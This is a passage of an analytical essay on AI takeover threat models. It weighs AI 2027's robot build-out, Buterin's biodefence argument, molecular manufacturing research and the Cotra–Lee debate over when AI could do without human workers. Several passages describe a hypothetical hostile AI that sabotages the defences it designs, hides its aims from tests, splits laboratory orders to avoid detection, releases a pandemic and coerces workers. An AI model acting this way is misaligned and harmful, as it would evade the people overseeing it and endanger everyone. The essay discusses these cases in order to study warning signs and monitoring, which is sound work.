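That answers the objection about permits better than the one about supply chains. Waiving a permit doesn't shorten the long wait for a large electrical transformer, and even in Binder's model, it takes a few years to reach tens of millions of robots a year. *AI 2027* predicts that the young robot economy will grow faster by trading with the human economy and cannibalising it, but Binder's finding about existing buildings and machines suggests that cannibalising them would help only a little.

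*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a rival scenario on LessWrong, is much slower. From 2028 to 2030, its household robots are about as reliable and widely adopted as Waymo's taxis were in 2025.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote AI 2027, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group then recalculated when AI would go from fully automating programming to superintelligence, a step that takes up most of 2027 in the scenario. At 65% of the pace, that step would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

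Their timelines have since shortened again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the arrival of an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. In August the project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly further.

If superintelligence arrived in mid-2030 and the later events in the story followed at their original intervals, the zones would be making a million robots a month by mid-2031, and the attack would come around the end of 2032. But the predictions the group graded were about things like test scores, revenue and computing power, so they provide no evidence about whether factories could multiply this quickly.

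A slower build-out would keep the AI dependent on people for longer. That would be very useful if people still controlled their governments, but in the story they have already lost control, so the delay would mostly make the AI wait.

A detailed story also doesn't show how likely any of this is, only that the events could fit together. If the race ending needed eight steps, and each had an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence would have only about a 17% chance. Other sequences could end the same way, so the danger could be greater than the chance of this particular story. AI 2027 describes its story as one of many possible futures.

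### Whether the defenders would keep up

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says he thinks the scenario is less consistent than it seems. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though medicine cures most diseases in the same story. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to put air filters and sensors in people's buildings.

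He estimates how much such measures would slow an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together that is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

In a population without immunity, a person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others. An eighteenfold cut would bring this down to one or fewer, so outbreaks would die out. But Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 times for the total reduction, and measles would still spread after a tenfold cut. He accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did.

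His more modest argument is stronger. Constantly testing the environment for unknown viruses could reveal an attack before it reached everyone. An AI that already held a powerful position might then decide not to risk an attack that would probably fail in part.

This deterrent should work best while the AI still needs people. In 2028, survivors of a failed attack could refuse to run its power stations. By mid-2030, the AI has robots to run them, so survivors would have to destroy machines spread across the world to stop it.

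Buterin names three conditions for such defences to succeed. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. The AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. It also must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. In the race ending, the AI has captured government and the media by 2030, so at least two of these conditions have failed.

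Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that if the only superintelligences are hostile, they will design the defences and can make sure that the important defences don't work. He concedes that real events would probably be messier than the story, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike. He would still expect people to lose if their government and the leading company trusted a hostile superintelligence.

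In the comments, Tom Davidson of Forethought suggests a way to catch the sabotage. The company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had a great idea the AI had missed, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what the omission meant. He argues that outside experts could already list reforms that would stop OpenAI from gaining too much power, and few people treat its failure to adopt them as proof of bad intentions.

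Davidson's test could still help if enough people inside the company were already suspicious. Kokotajlo accepts that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI. His co-author Eli Lifland adds that the AIs would have to stop people from learning how to test their aims. He thinks superintelligences could probably do this, but that having to do it for long might seriously constrain AIs only somewhat smarter than people. A slow robot build-out would therefore give people more chances to discover the AIs' real aims.

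Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even during the fastest progress, and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. *AI 2027* put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind. When the AI Futures Project graded the story, the top American companies were at most about two months apart. That is encouraging for Buterin's argument, but a close race also gives each company a reason not to stop.

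### Agreeing on the sign beforehand

A visible build-out can work as a warning only if people have agreed in advance which signs call for which actions. Nobody in AI 2027 has done this, so the committee has to use ambiguous evidence to decide whether Agent-4 is hostile, with a rival close behind. Under an earlier agreement, it could have answered an easier question, such as whether the monitoring tools had raised more unexplained alarms than a fixed limit. If they had, the company would have had to stop using Agent-4 until somebody explained the alarms.

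A limit on the number of robots would come too late in this story, because by then officials would probably ask the AI whether to keep it. The warning sign would have to come earlier, such as a proposal to let AI plan an industrial zone without the normal rules. The agreed response might be to refuse permission unless people kept doing certain frequent and essential jobs there, such as operating the power supply. This would deliberately keep the zone dependent on people. It would grow more slowly, but its workers could stop it within days.

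People would also have to check the signs themselves, since Agent-5 corrupts the systems meant to monitor it. Inspectors could count the robots leaving a factory, or time how long a production line ran without workers.

No country will want to accept such limits alone. RAND finds that almost all, and perhaps all, broad restrictions on what robots can do would threaten a country's economic competitiveness. In the story, China offers major concessions in November 2027 in return for a pause, and most Americans favour talks. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why America should stop when it is winning. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published as a recommendation in July 2026, instead has both governments act early enough to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

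An agreement would also have to settle what happens when people disagree about a sign. OpenBrain's committee kept Agent-4 running on a 6–4 vote. Under a rule requiring eight of the ten members to vote to continue, the same vote would have shut it down.

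## Molecular manufacturing: a technology that would bypass existing factories

The AI in *AI 2027* needs governments to welcome its robot industry, because an industry as large as the world economy would be hard to hide. Molecular manufacturing, a proposed technology in which machines the size of large molecules build products and more machines out of common elements, would avoid this problem. If it worked as its supporters hope, an AI could start with something too small to see, multiply it within days, and do without today's mines, chip plants and power grid. No other route would end its dependence on humans so abruptly. But nobody has built such a machine, and scientists have argued for decades about whether anyone could.

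### Drexler's factories

The American engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and worked out the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients that collide at random. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine presses a reactive molecule against an exact spot so that it can bond only there. The machine pushes a tool holding a small cargo, such as a pair of carbon atoms, against a surface until the cargo bonds, then pulls the tool away. If the cargo's bond to the tool breaks before its bond to the surface, the cargo stays where the machine put it.

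Drexler's factories would contain gears, bearings, conveyor belts and arms, all far smaller than a cell. He wanted to make them from diamond-like materials, which are stiff, so the parts would bend and shake less. In *Nanosystems* he calculated that each device could perform about a million operations a second, and that a desktop factory weighing about a kilogram could make a kilogram of products in about an hour. If the factory could make all of its own parts, it could also copy itself in about an hour.

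Such a factory wouldn't be enough to free an AI from people. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research project founded to develop the idea, describes a machine that needs electricity, cooling and simple chemicals such as natural gas, propane or acetylene. If people vanished, the gas and power would soon stop. The AI would first have to use the factory to build its own sources of power and raw material, perhaps solar cells and equipment for taking carbon out of the air.

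### Starting from living things

Cells already do much of what Drexler wanted. They assemble proteins by following instructions, and a single alga can turn sunlight, air, water and a few minerals into another alga. In a 1981 paper, Drexler suggested designing proteins as the first tools, which could then build stiffer tools.

Yudkowsky's scenario in *AGI Ruin* (2022) follows the same order. An AI orders custom-made proteins online, then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know it is an AI to mix them. The proteins form a crude first factory, which builds better machines. These include "diamondoid bacteria", which copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound on what a very intelligent AI could do, because such an AI might think of something better.

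Readers who find this far-fetched often suggest a pandemic as a more believable example. Yudkowsky replied on LessWrong that this leaves out half of the argument, because a pandemic could kill people but wouldn't give the AI an industry to replace them. He suggested the AI might repurpose algae to build enough computing hardware to run on.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells a slower story. The AI escapes from its developer and at first works through people and companies. It releases a disease that kills many people, and the survivors use AI and robots to fill the vacant jobs. The AI masters molecular machines only later, so people keep working for it for some time and build many of the machines that replace them.

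### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and soft machines

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a ball-shaped form of carbon. Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a tiny robot could never build things atom by atom. To control a reaction, it would have to hold every atom near the site, and there wouldn't be room for that many "fingers". The atoms would also stick to the fingers, so the robot couldn't release them.

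Drexler and Smalley debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers, and pointed out that cells build complicated molecules without them. Smalley answered that cells do their chemistry in water, which rules out making steel, silicon crystals and most other materials used in modern technology. *grey goo is unlikely*, an essay sceptical of self-copying nanomachines, mentions the complaint that Smalley invented an unworkable approach and then argued against it.

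The physicist Richard Jones raises a different objection in *Soft Machines* (2004). He explains that molecule-sized objects shake constantly because other molecules keep hitting them, and that surfaces at that scale stick together. Cells make use of both effects. Their parts are floppy, bump into each other at random and stick where their shapes match. Rigid gears and arms would have to work despite the shaking and sticking, so Jones doubts that Drexler's designs are a good way to engineer at this scale. His objection leaves the biological route open, since cells already work at this scale.

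*grey goo is unlikely* adds some practical limits. A microscopic machine couldn't melt material as a 3D printer does, because at that size it can't keep one part much hotter than the rest. Machines in the open would also have to find every element they needed. Algae and bacteria often stop multiplying because they run out of iron. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum replied to this kind of objection that one published design was more than 91% carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen by weight. They thought a machine made almost entirely of these elements was possible in theory, though very difficult. But even carbon is thinly spread in air. A cubic metre holds about a fifth of a gram, so a machine would need all the carbon in about five million cubic metres to collect a tonne.

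In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the dispute, took no side, and recommended experiments. It accepted that the calculations could be done, but concluded that no one could yet predict which reactions such factories could perform, how fast and efficiently they would run, or how many errors they would make.

### What laboratories have built

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal, a pseudonymous physicist who simulates materials at this scale, reviewed the record of the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle had led since the early 2000s. The collaboration had hoped to achieve large-scale molecular assembly by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all of its published work was theoretical, and only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham.

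Moriarty's team gave up on diamond after ten months. They needed to see the surface to know whether they had placed an atom, and apparently only one group in the world had ever imaged that diamond surface clearly enough. They moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. titotal concluded that the field was "fairly dead" and guessed that, at the current rate of research, molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all.

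It has since revived. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company funded by the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government, has published a series of results, and Freitas and Merkle are among the authors. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes the company's method and reports its use to remove single hydrogen atoms from silicon.

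A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. The company's researchers instead scatter upright tool molecules on one piece of silicon and bring a second, flat piece close to them. Each molecule acts as the microscope's tip and can also deliver a cargo to the flat piece. The image changes when the cargo leaves, so the researchers can tell that something has happened, which Moriarty's team could not do on diamond.

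*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes using this method to place pairs of carbon atoms on silicon. The researchers first coated the silicon with hydrogen, then removed two hydrogen atoms at the target so that the carbon could easily bond only there. Their largest pattern was an X made from 18 carbon atoms. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes trying the same tool on bare silicon, where it gave much less control, and then designing a second tool to remove silicon atoms.

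| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the second tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

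These results answer part of Smalley's objection. One molecule can put carbon where the researchers want it, without extra fingers to hold the neighbouring atoms. But sticking was a problem on bare silicon, where the tool often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface when it was supposed to leave carbon behind.

The success rates are much better than sceptics expected. One LessWrong commenter recalled that error rates had been stuck above 80% per atom since the 1990s. Still, errors accumulate quickly. The chance of getting the first four operations in the table right in a row is

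0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84 ≈ 70%,

and that produces a pattern of only eight carbon atoms. A useful machine part might take a million operations. To have an even chance of making one without a mistake, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million, roughly 40,000 times lower than the best rate for placing carbon. The perfect score for removing silicon is less conclusive than it looks, because 163 successes in a row are still compatible with an error rate of almost 2%.

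A factory could tolerate more errors if it could find and correct them, and Blue and colleagues took a small step towards this by removing stray silicon atoms. But their experiments and those of Cowie and colleagues took place in a near-perfect vacuum, mostly at about −269°C. Each tool molecule delivers one cargo and then has to be replaced. Chemists make the tools by ordinary methods and a full-sized microscope moves them, so nothing in the experiments is close to being able to copy itself.

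### Thinking and testing

How suddenly a superintelligent AI could build a working molecular factory depends largely on how much of the work it could do by thinking. If it could design the factory in simulation and get it right the first time, people might see only a few deliveries. If it needed years of experiments, it would also need laboratories, which people currently run.

Yudkowsky expects an AI to need much less evidence than people do. In *AGI Ruin* he points out that each bit of information in a result can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. At that rate, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no experiments could pick the right design out of a million. But real experiments give noisy answers, and this works only if the right design is among the million. Yudkowsky also accepts that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be impractical, so an AI would have to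 apply what it had learned elsewhere.

titotal doubts that theory can replace much of the testing. The equations that govern atoms are too hard to solve exactly for anything large, so physicists use approximations, and a good simulation can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer. In one of the Nanofactory Collaboration's simulations, a tool failed to leave its carbon on diamond four times out of five. A later simulation by the project had the same tool succeeding every time. And no simulation had warned Moriarty's team that they wouldn't be able to see the surface.

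The Ottawa results contain evidence for both sides. For a carbon pair to stay on the silicon, its bond to the tool has to break before its bond to the surface. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond to the tool was about 1% stronger. Based on bond strength alone, the method shouldn't have worked well, but it placed a pair in more than 90% of attempts. A simulation of the whole movement gave the right answer, but they published it alongside the experiment, so it wasn't a prediction made in advance.

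Theory was more accurate for the tool that removes silicon. Blue and colleagues reasoned that replacing a germanium atom in the tool with carbon would strengthen its grip on the cargo and make it pull silicon out of the surface more often. After they made that change and shortened the tool's legs, they never again saw it leave carbon behind. Calculation can therefore already point to good designs when the difference between two outcomes is large, but it is unreliable when the difference is small. A factory with thousands of kinds of parts would probably involve many cases where the difference is small.

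AI has made much faster progress with proteins. Yudkowsky recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could predict the shapes proteins fold into, a question he heard less often after the AI system AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures scientists had worked out in laboratories over about 50 years. No similar collection exists for diamond-like machines, so an AI would have a good reason to start with biology.

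AI systems can now design new proteins as well as predict their shapes. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that the company's model, Claude, matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing proteins that attach to chosen targets. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports that Doudna's team used an AI-based method to design a DNA-cutting enzyme unlike any found in nature. Each of these proteins does one fairly simple job. A first-stage factory would need many proteins working together to build something that no cell makes, and nobody has reported designing such a system.

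### The disputed enzyme discovery

A recent discovery shows what takes up the time when AI does biology. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, reports that Claude found an unusual system in the DNA of viruses with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. CRISPR is the bacterial system on which much of gene editing is based.

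Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that about 950 copies of Claude worked on the search in parallel for 21 hours. They identified more than 200,000 enzymes of one type, picked out about 3,500 systems to study further and narrowed these down to 20. One copy noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside one of the enzymes. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for this kind of analysis.

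The discovery's originality is disputed. NDTV's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, and that Anthropic claims only that Claude seems to have been the first to recognise important features of the system around it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research contains "essentially the same finding", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He had used Claude extensively in that research, and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) adds that his team had been sharing its work with the model.

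If Mestre is right, the case is weaker evidence that AI can make discoveries alone. Even on Anthropic's account, human scientists did all the laboratory work. Early experiments showed that cells copy the repeating DNA into short pieces of RNA, but nobody yet knows what the system does. The AI finished its search within a day, but months of experiments may follow before anyone knows whether it found something useful.

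Automated laboratories could shorten that stage. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the model GPT-5 had planned more than 36,000 small experiments in a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. People still prepared the chemicals and loaded the machines. The AI was also improving a process that already worked, which is much easier than inventing a new kind of machine.

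Robots can run thousands of experiments at once, but an experiment that depends on earlier results has to wait for them. If each round of experiments takes a week and the AI needs 100 rounds, the research takes about two years, however many robots it has. If better simulations reduce that to 10 rounds, it takes ten weeks. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and titotal is about how many rounds would be needed, and nobody has a good way to estimate that for an AI much cleverer than people.

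One reader of titotal's review objected that the pace of human research is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. Another asked what could count as evidence against the idea, if not the physical difficulties. Others debated whether Yudkowsky's wider argument would be weaker if diamondoid machines turned out to be impossible. He had offered them only as an example, but one commenter argued that people choose their clearest examples, so when one fails they should become at least slightly less confident. The example matters more to the question of whether dependence could end abruptly, because the alternatives that use ordinary robots are slower and easier to see.

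### How fast copies could multiply

Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area for their weight and so can take in material more quickly. Forethought uses living things to estimate how fast machines might eventually double. Some bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in good conditions in about six weeks. Forethought puts nanotechnology last in its account of an industrial explosion, but allows that AI might invent it sooner.

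The table shows how quickly machines would multiply at these speeds, using doubling times of two hours for bacteria and three days for fruit flies. The last column covers growth from a trillionth of a gram, roughly the weight of a bacterium, to a tonne, which takes about 60 doublings.

| Machines that double as fast as | Doubling time | Thousandfold increase | From one bacterium's weight to a tonne |
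|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bacteria | 2 hours | 20 hours | 5 days |
| Fruit flies | 3 days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Rats | 6 weeks | 14 months | 7 years |
| Robots, on the earlier estimates | 1 year | 10 years | 60 years |

Living things reach these speeds only while they have plenty of food and space. The top row may be the least relevant, because Forethought doubts that anything as simple as a bacterium could build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains and can react to what they sense, but they may also be too limited. Rats are a more cautious comparison. A very simple replicator might not need a brain if an AI could send it instructions, but it would need a way to receive and follow them.

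A hostile AI would also need its replicators to make computers. Bacteria have been multiplying for billions of years without making anything like a computer chip. One LessWrong commenter thought that an AI might eventually master synthetic biology, but saw no easy route from there to huge numbers of chips. Until it found one, fast-growing microbes could not replace its failed servers. The AI could still use the microbes as a weapon and run on leftover chips in the meantime, but it would need robots or other machines to maintain the chips.

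### What the research might leave behind

Diamond-like machines would be the easier kind to detect during development. The Ottawa experiments needed special microscopes, extreme cold and very pure surfaces, and more than 40 people were credited on the results. Few laboratories have such equipment, so governments could plausibly keep a list of those that do and ask what each was building. A sudden rise in orders for these microscopes, or a laboratory that stopped publishing just as its error rates were falling, would be worth investigating.

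Biological research would be much harder to recognise. Thousands of laboratories order custom DNA and proteins for ordinary reasons, and an AI could divide its work among several so that none saw the whole plan. Many suppliers check orders against lists of known dangers, but a completely new danger wouldn't be on them. AI companies now have their own laboratories. Anthropic formed its biology group in the spring of 2026, and according to NDTV, news of its laboratory came out only days before the enzyme announcement. The company had a normal commercial reason to open it, but a hostile AI could use an existing laboratory of this kind.

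titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping an attempt to build Drexler's machines, provided that they bothered to look. That seems fair if the AI needs many rounds of experiments, because each round gives technicians a chance to notice something odd and suppliers a chance to refuse an order. One reader replied that a patient AI might happily spend months or years on the work if it could stay hidden. It might not have that long if its developer was about to replace it or a rival AI was close behind.

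An AI that needed to act quickly might therefore prefer ordinary robots. One LessWrong commenter suspected that persuading people to allow robot mines and factories would be easier and quicker than inventing a compact machine that copied itself from raw materials. If so, molecular manufacturing may arrive only after AI has stopped depending on people.

If molecular manufacturing came first, people would have to act during the research. Once a machine that copied itself every two hours began multiplying in the open, the machines would weigh a tonne in about five days. For most of that time there would be almost nothing to see, since after three days they would still weigh less than a tenth of a gram in total.

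## Forecasts and what to measure: the debate between Cotra and Lee

People might get a few days of visible warning from a microscopic machine that copied itself, and years from a robot industry. So it matters which comes first, and when. The clearest forecasts come from Cotra and Lee, who argued about self-sufficient AI on Twitter and then debated it in Asterisk magazine in 2026.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population will more likely than not exist within ten years, and in Planned Obsolescence she allows that it might exist within five. Lee thinks twenty years is the shortest plausible timeline, and he puts the chance of such a population existing by then below 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

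If the probability is the same every year, a 50% chance over ten years is about 6.7% a year, and a 10% chance over twenty years is about 0.5% a year. So Cotra thinks the event is at least twelve times as likely as Lee does in any given year of the next decade.

Even so, waiting would be a slow way to find out who is right. At these yearly rates, someone who starts by giving the two forecasts equal weight should still give Cotra's about 45% after three years without self-sufficient AI, and about 35% after ten. Anyone who wants to know sooner has to look for earlier signs.

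### Where the gap comes from

Lee is cautious partly because one of his own forecasts was wrong. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carried people's lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, although he doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough. He suspects they spread slowly because making them reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, people still had to maintain them, and the profit on each delivery was small.

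Cotra has erred in the other direction, by underestimating how fast AI would improve. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she published an article called "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)", because predictions she had made in January were already starting to come true. Lee's lesson came from machines that spread more slowly than he expected. Both could be right about their own subject, since better software doesn't stop the motor in a robot's elbow from wearing out.

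They disagree less about how quickly robots could multiply once good ones exist. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. That isn't slow, since today's 40,000 or so humanoids would have to double in number every 11 to 21 months to reach even 100 million in that time. But Lee doesn't think today's humanoids are that prototype. Subtracting the 10 to 20 years from his median leaves a wait of 30 to 40 years for one.

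Cotra thinks existing robot bodies may be nearly good enough. She asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed on that and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that production and cost become very predictable once the process has started, but said repairs were a separate problem, and that a robot that had to go back to the factory every week would not be worth buying.

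He also thinks a machine with human abilities might need a radically different technology. Aeroplanes are more sophisticated than birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building one that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

The rest of the gap comes from Cotra's other route, in which superintelligent AI invents tiny self-copying machines and needs few robots. She finds it hard to argue that the chance of this is very low. Lee thinks it could take decades. With invented numbers, suppose robots have a 40% chance of making AI self-sufficient within ten years, and the other route independently has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is

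1 − (0.6 × 0.8) = 52%.

If robots then proved disappointing and their chance fell to 10%, the total would still be 28%, so a forecast like Cotra's would drop but remain far from Lee's.

Lee had also said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. If he is right that bodies are the obstacle, the software will be ready first, and the number of good robots will be a fairly good measure of how much AI still depends on people. If Cotra is right, capable bodies may accumulate before the software is ready. The RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger in that case, warning that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI or its users.

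### What each of them would watch

When Collier asked what the next two or three years might reveal, Cotra began with robot hands. She wants to know whether anybody could build a great one for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which might fall as companies make more of them; otherwise, somebody still has to work out how to build one. She wants graphs of how good robot hands are and how fast companies are making humanoids. She also expects general-purpose robot software to improve noticeably within a couple of years, and would move her dates for the robot route later if it stagnated.

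Robot production might grow faster than robot hands improve. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* explains that a humanoid's motors, magnets and bearings have much in common with electric car parts, so factories already make similar components in bulk. No comparable industry supports the production of force and touch sensors. The result could be many cheap robots with poor hands, though Lee thinks such robots could still do most tasks.

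Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their abilities, and especially their cost and ease of repair. He said that a rapid takeoff in numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were "not amazing". By that test, the evidence may already count slightly against him, since Counterpoint estimates that shipments nearly quadrupled in a year. But shipments grew from a very small base, and the figures don't show how long a robot runs before it breaks.

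Lee calls humanoids a "canary in the coal mine" because he expects other robots to spread whether or not AI is close to replacing people. He expects factories to buy more stationary robot arms and trucks to drive themselves, while people still carry the parts and unload the trucks. A boom in specialised robots would therefore fit both his forecast and Cotra's. A company that buys humanoids in bulk, however, is probably trying to replace those remaining workers too. If humanoids took over a growing share of all jobs, Lee could imagine them reaching 100% after a decade or so.

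Cotra is less concerned with the kind of robot than with the share of physical work that machines already do at TSMC and in power production. If her forecast is right, that share should rise over the next few years. If it doesn't, she will conclude that things are moving more slowly than she forecast, whatever happens with humanoid robots. She concedes that replacing the last workers might take fully humanoid robots or something more exotic.

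Vermeer and colleagues give another reason to watch humanoids. A hacker can do more with a general-purpose robot than with a specialised one, so each humanoid in service is a bigger risk.

But the number of humanoids means little without the number of people they would have to replace. Today's humanoids might replace 42,000 workers, a tiny share of a workforce of tens of millions. If specialised machines had already reduced the workforce AI needs to 50,000, the same humanoids could replace most of it, provided they had the skills and were in the right places.

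### Counting the people AI still needs

Cotra would like someone to directly track the headcount, the smallest number of people whose work could sustain a given AI population. She asks how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and the headcount is everyone else. She guesses that it is currently tens of millions.

The phrase "a given AI population" matters because a growing population may need more workers in total even as each AI needs fewer. The size of today's population is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that a company like OpenAI has the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", each matching one person on the tasks AI can already do, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. If it took 30 million people to sustain that company's AIs, each digital worker would need about four people at the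 7 million estimate, 75 at the low end of the interval, and a tenth of a person at the high end.

Collier raised another difficulty, which is that the industries behind AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. Input-output tables, which Binder used to estimate industrial growth, could provide a rough first answer:

N = l (I − A)⁻¹ y

Here y is what an AI population uses in a year, including replacement chips and machines. A is the table of what each industry uses up from the others, I is the identity matrix, and l is the number of workers each industry employs per unit of output. The formula adds the workers at the data centres to those at their suppliers, their suppliers' suppliers and so on. It counts people who have jobs now, but an AI might be able to do without some of them. It also leaves out the farmers who feed these workers.

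Cotra cares about the difference between a million people and a thousand because a small group is much easier to coerce or recruit. Paying 30 million people $1 million a year each would cost $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world's output, while paying 3,000 people that much would cost $3 billion, less than one very large AI data centre. A few thousand people could also live in one town, out of contact with everyone else.

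Lee doubts that the number of people needed could fall to thousands while any were still needed at all. People climb telephone poles, cut timber and crawl under buildings to connect cables, and they do these jobs all over the world. He isn't sure whether the total is millions or hundreds of millions, but he is confident it's more than thousands.

### Survival without maintainers

The RAND study that Vermeer led in 2025 shows how the headcount is relevant to whether an AI could cause human extinction. One of the study's four requirements for an AI to do so, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), is the ability "to survive and operate without human maintainers". In the study's pandemic scenario, isolated communities would survive the first outbreak, and the AI would have to find and kill them after the people who maintained it had died. RAND expects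 the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly have shut down by then.

This requires less than self-sufficiency. The AI would only have to keep running until it had finished, so it might need to operate unattended for years, but not to maintain a chip industry.

Vermeer calculates in Scientific American that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. That would be far too few if AI needed 30 million workers, but plenty if it needed only 5,000 people to follow simple instructions, although somebody would have to gather them. But of 10,000 people with a rare skill, only one would survive on average. A useful headcount would therefore separate people who need specialised knowledge from people an AI could direct through an earpiece, as Cotra suggests.

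An AI's need for many workers protects people only if those workers can refuse to work. In its reply to RAND, Existential Risk Observatory notes that the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people and that the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. An AI that needed 30 million workers could frighten all of them into working.

### What a falling headcount would hide

Existing computers and spare parts make the headcount harder to interpret, because an AI might need many people eventually but none for several years. One solution is to ask how many people it needs to keep running for a given period. The earlier example, with four tasks that each employ 250 people, shows the difference, assuming every task has just been done.

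| Tasks people still do | To last a week | To last six months | To last five years | To last indefinitely |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Daily, monthly, yearly, ten-yearly | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Monthly, yearly, ten-yearly | 0 | 250 | 500 | 750 |
| Monthly, ten-yearly | 0 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Ten-yearly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 |

When the last column falls from 500 to 250, the five-year figure drops to zero. With a large enough surplus of chips, that could happen while chip production still required millions of workers.

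Abilities that nobody has used yet cause a similar problem, because one software update could cut the headcount overnight. Inspectors could report one number for the machines as they are and another for the same machines with the best software available, but the second would require tests.

The headcount would give almost no warning of a shift to molecular manufacturing. While an AI was developing the technology in a laboratory, mines and chip plants would employ as many people as before, and AI would still need all of them. The number would collapse only once the new machines could replace the whole supply chain. Anyone worried about this route would have to monitor laboratories instead.

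Even for ordinary automation, the count would become least reliable as it approached zero. It may include people whose jobs a machine could do, but who remain because the law requires someone to be there or because replacing them isn't worth the trouble. An error of 5,000 people hardly matters when the total is 30 million, but when the official count is 5,000, it could mean that AI no longer needs anyone. This helps explain why Cotra expects a period when nobody is sure whether AI is self-sufficient.

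### Who collects these figures

Nobody appears to publish the headcount. Nobody seems to have published a large survey of experts on Cotra's question either, so the forecasts rest mainly on two people's judgement.

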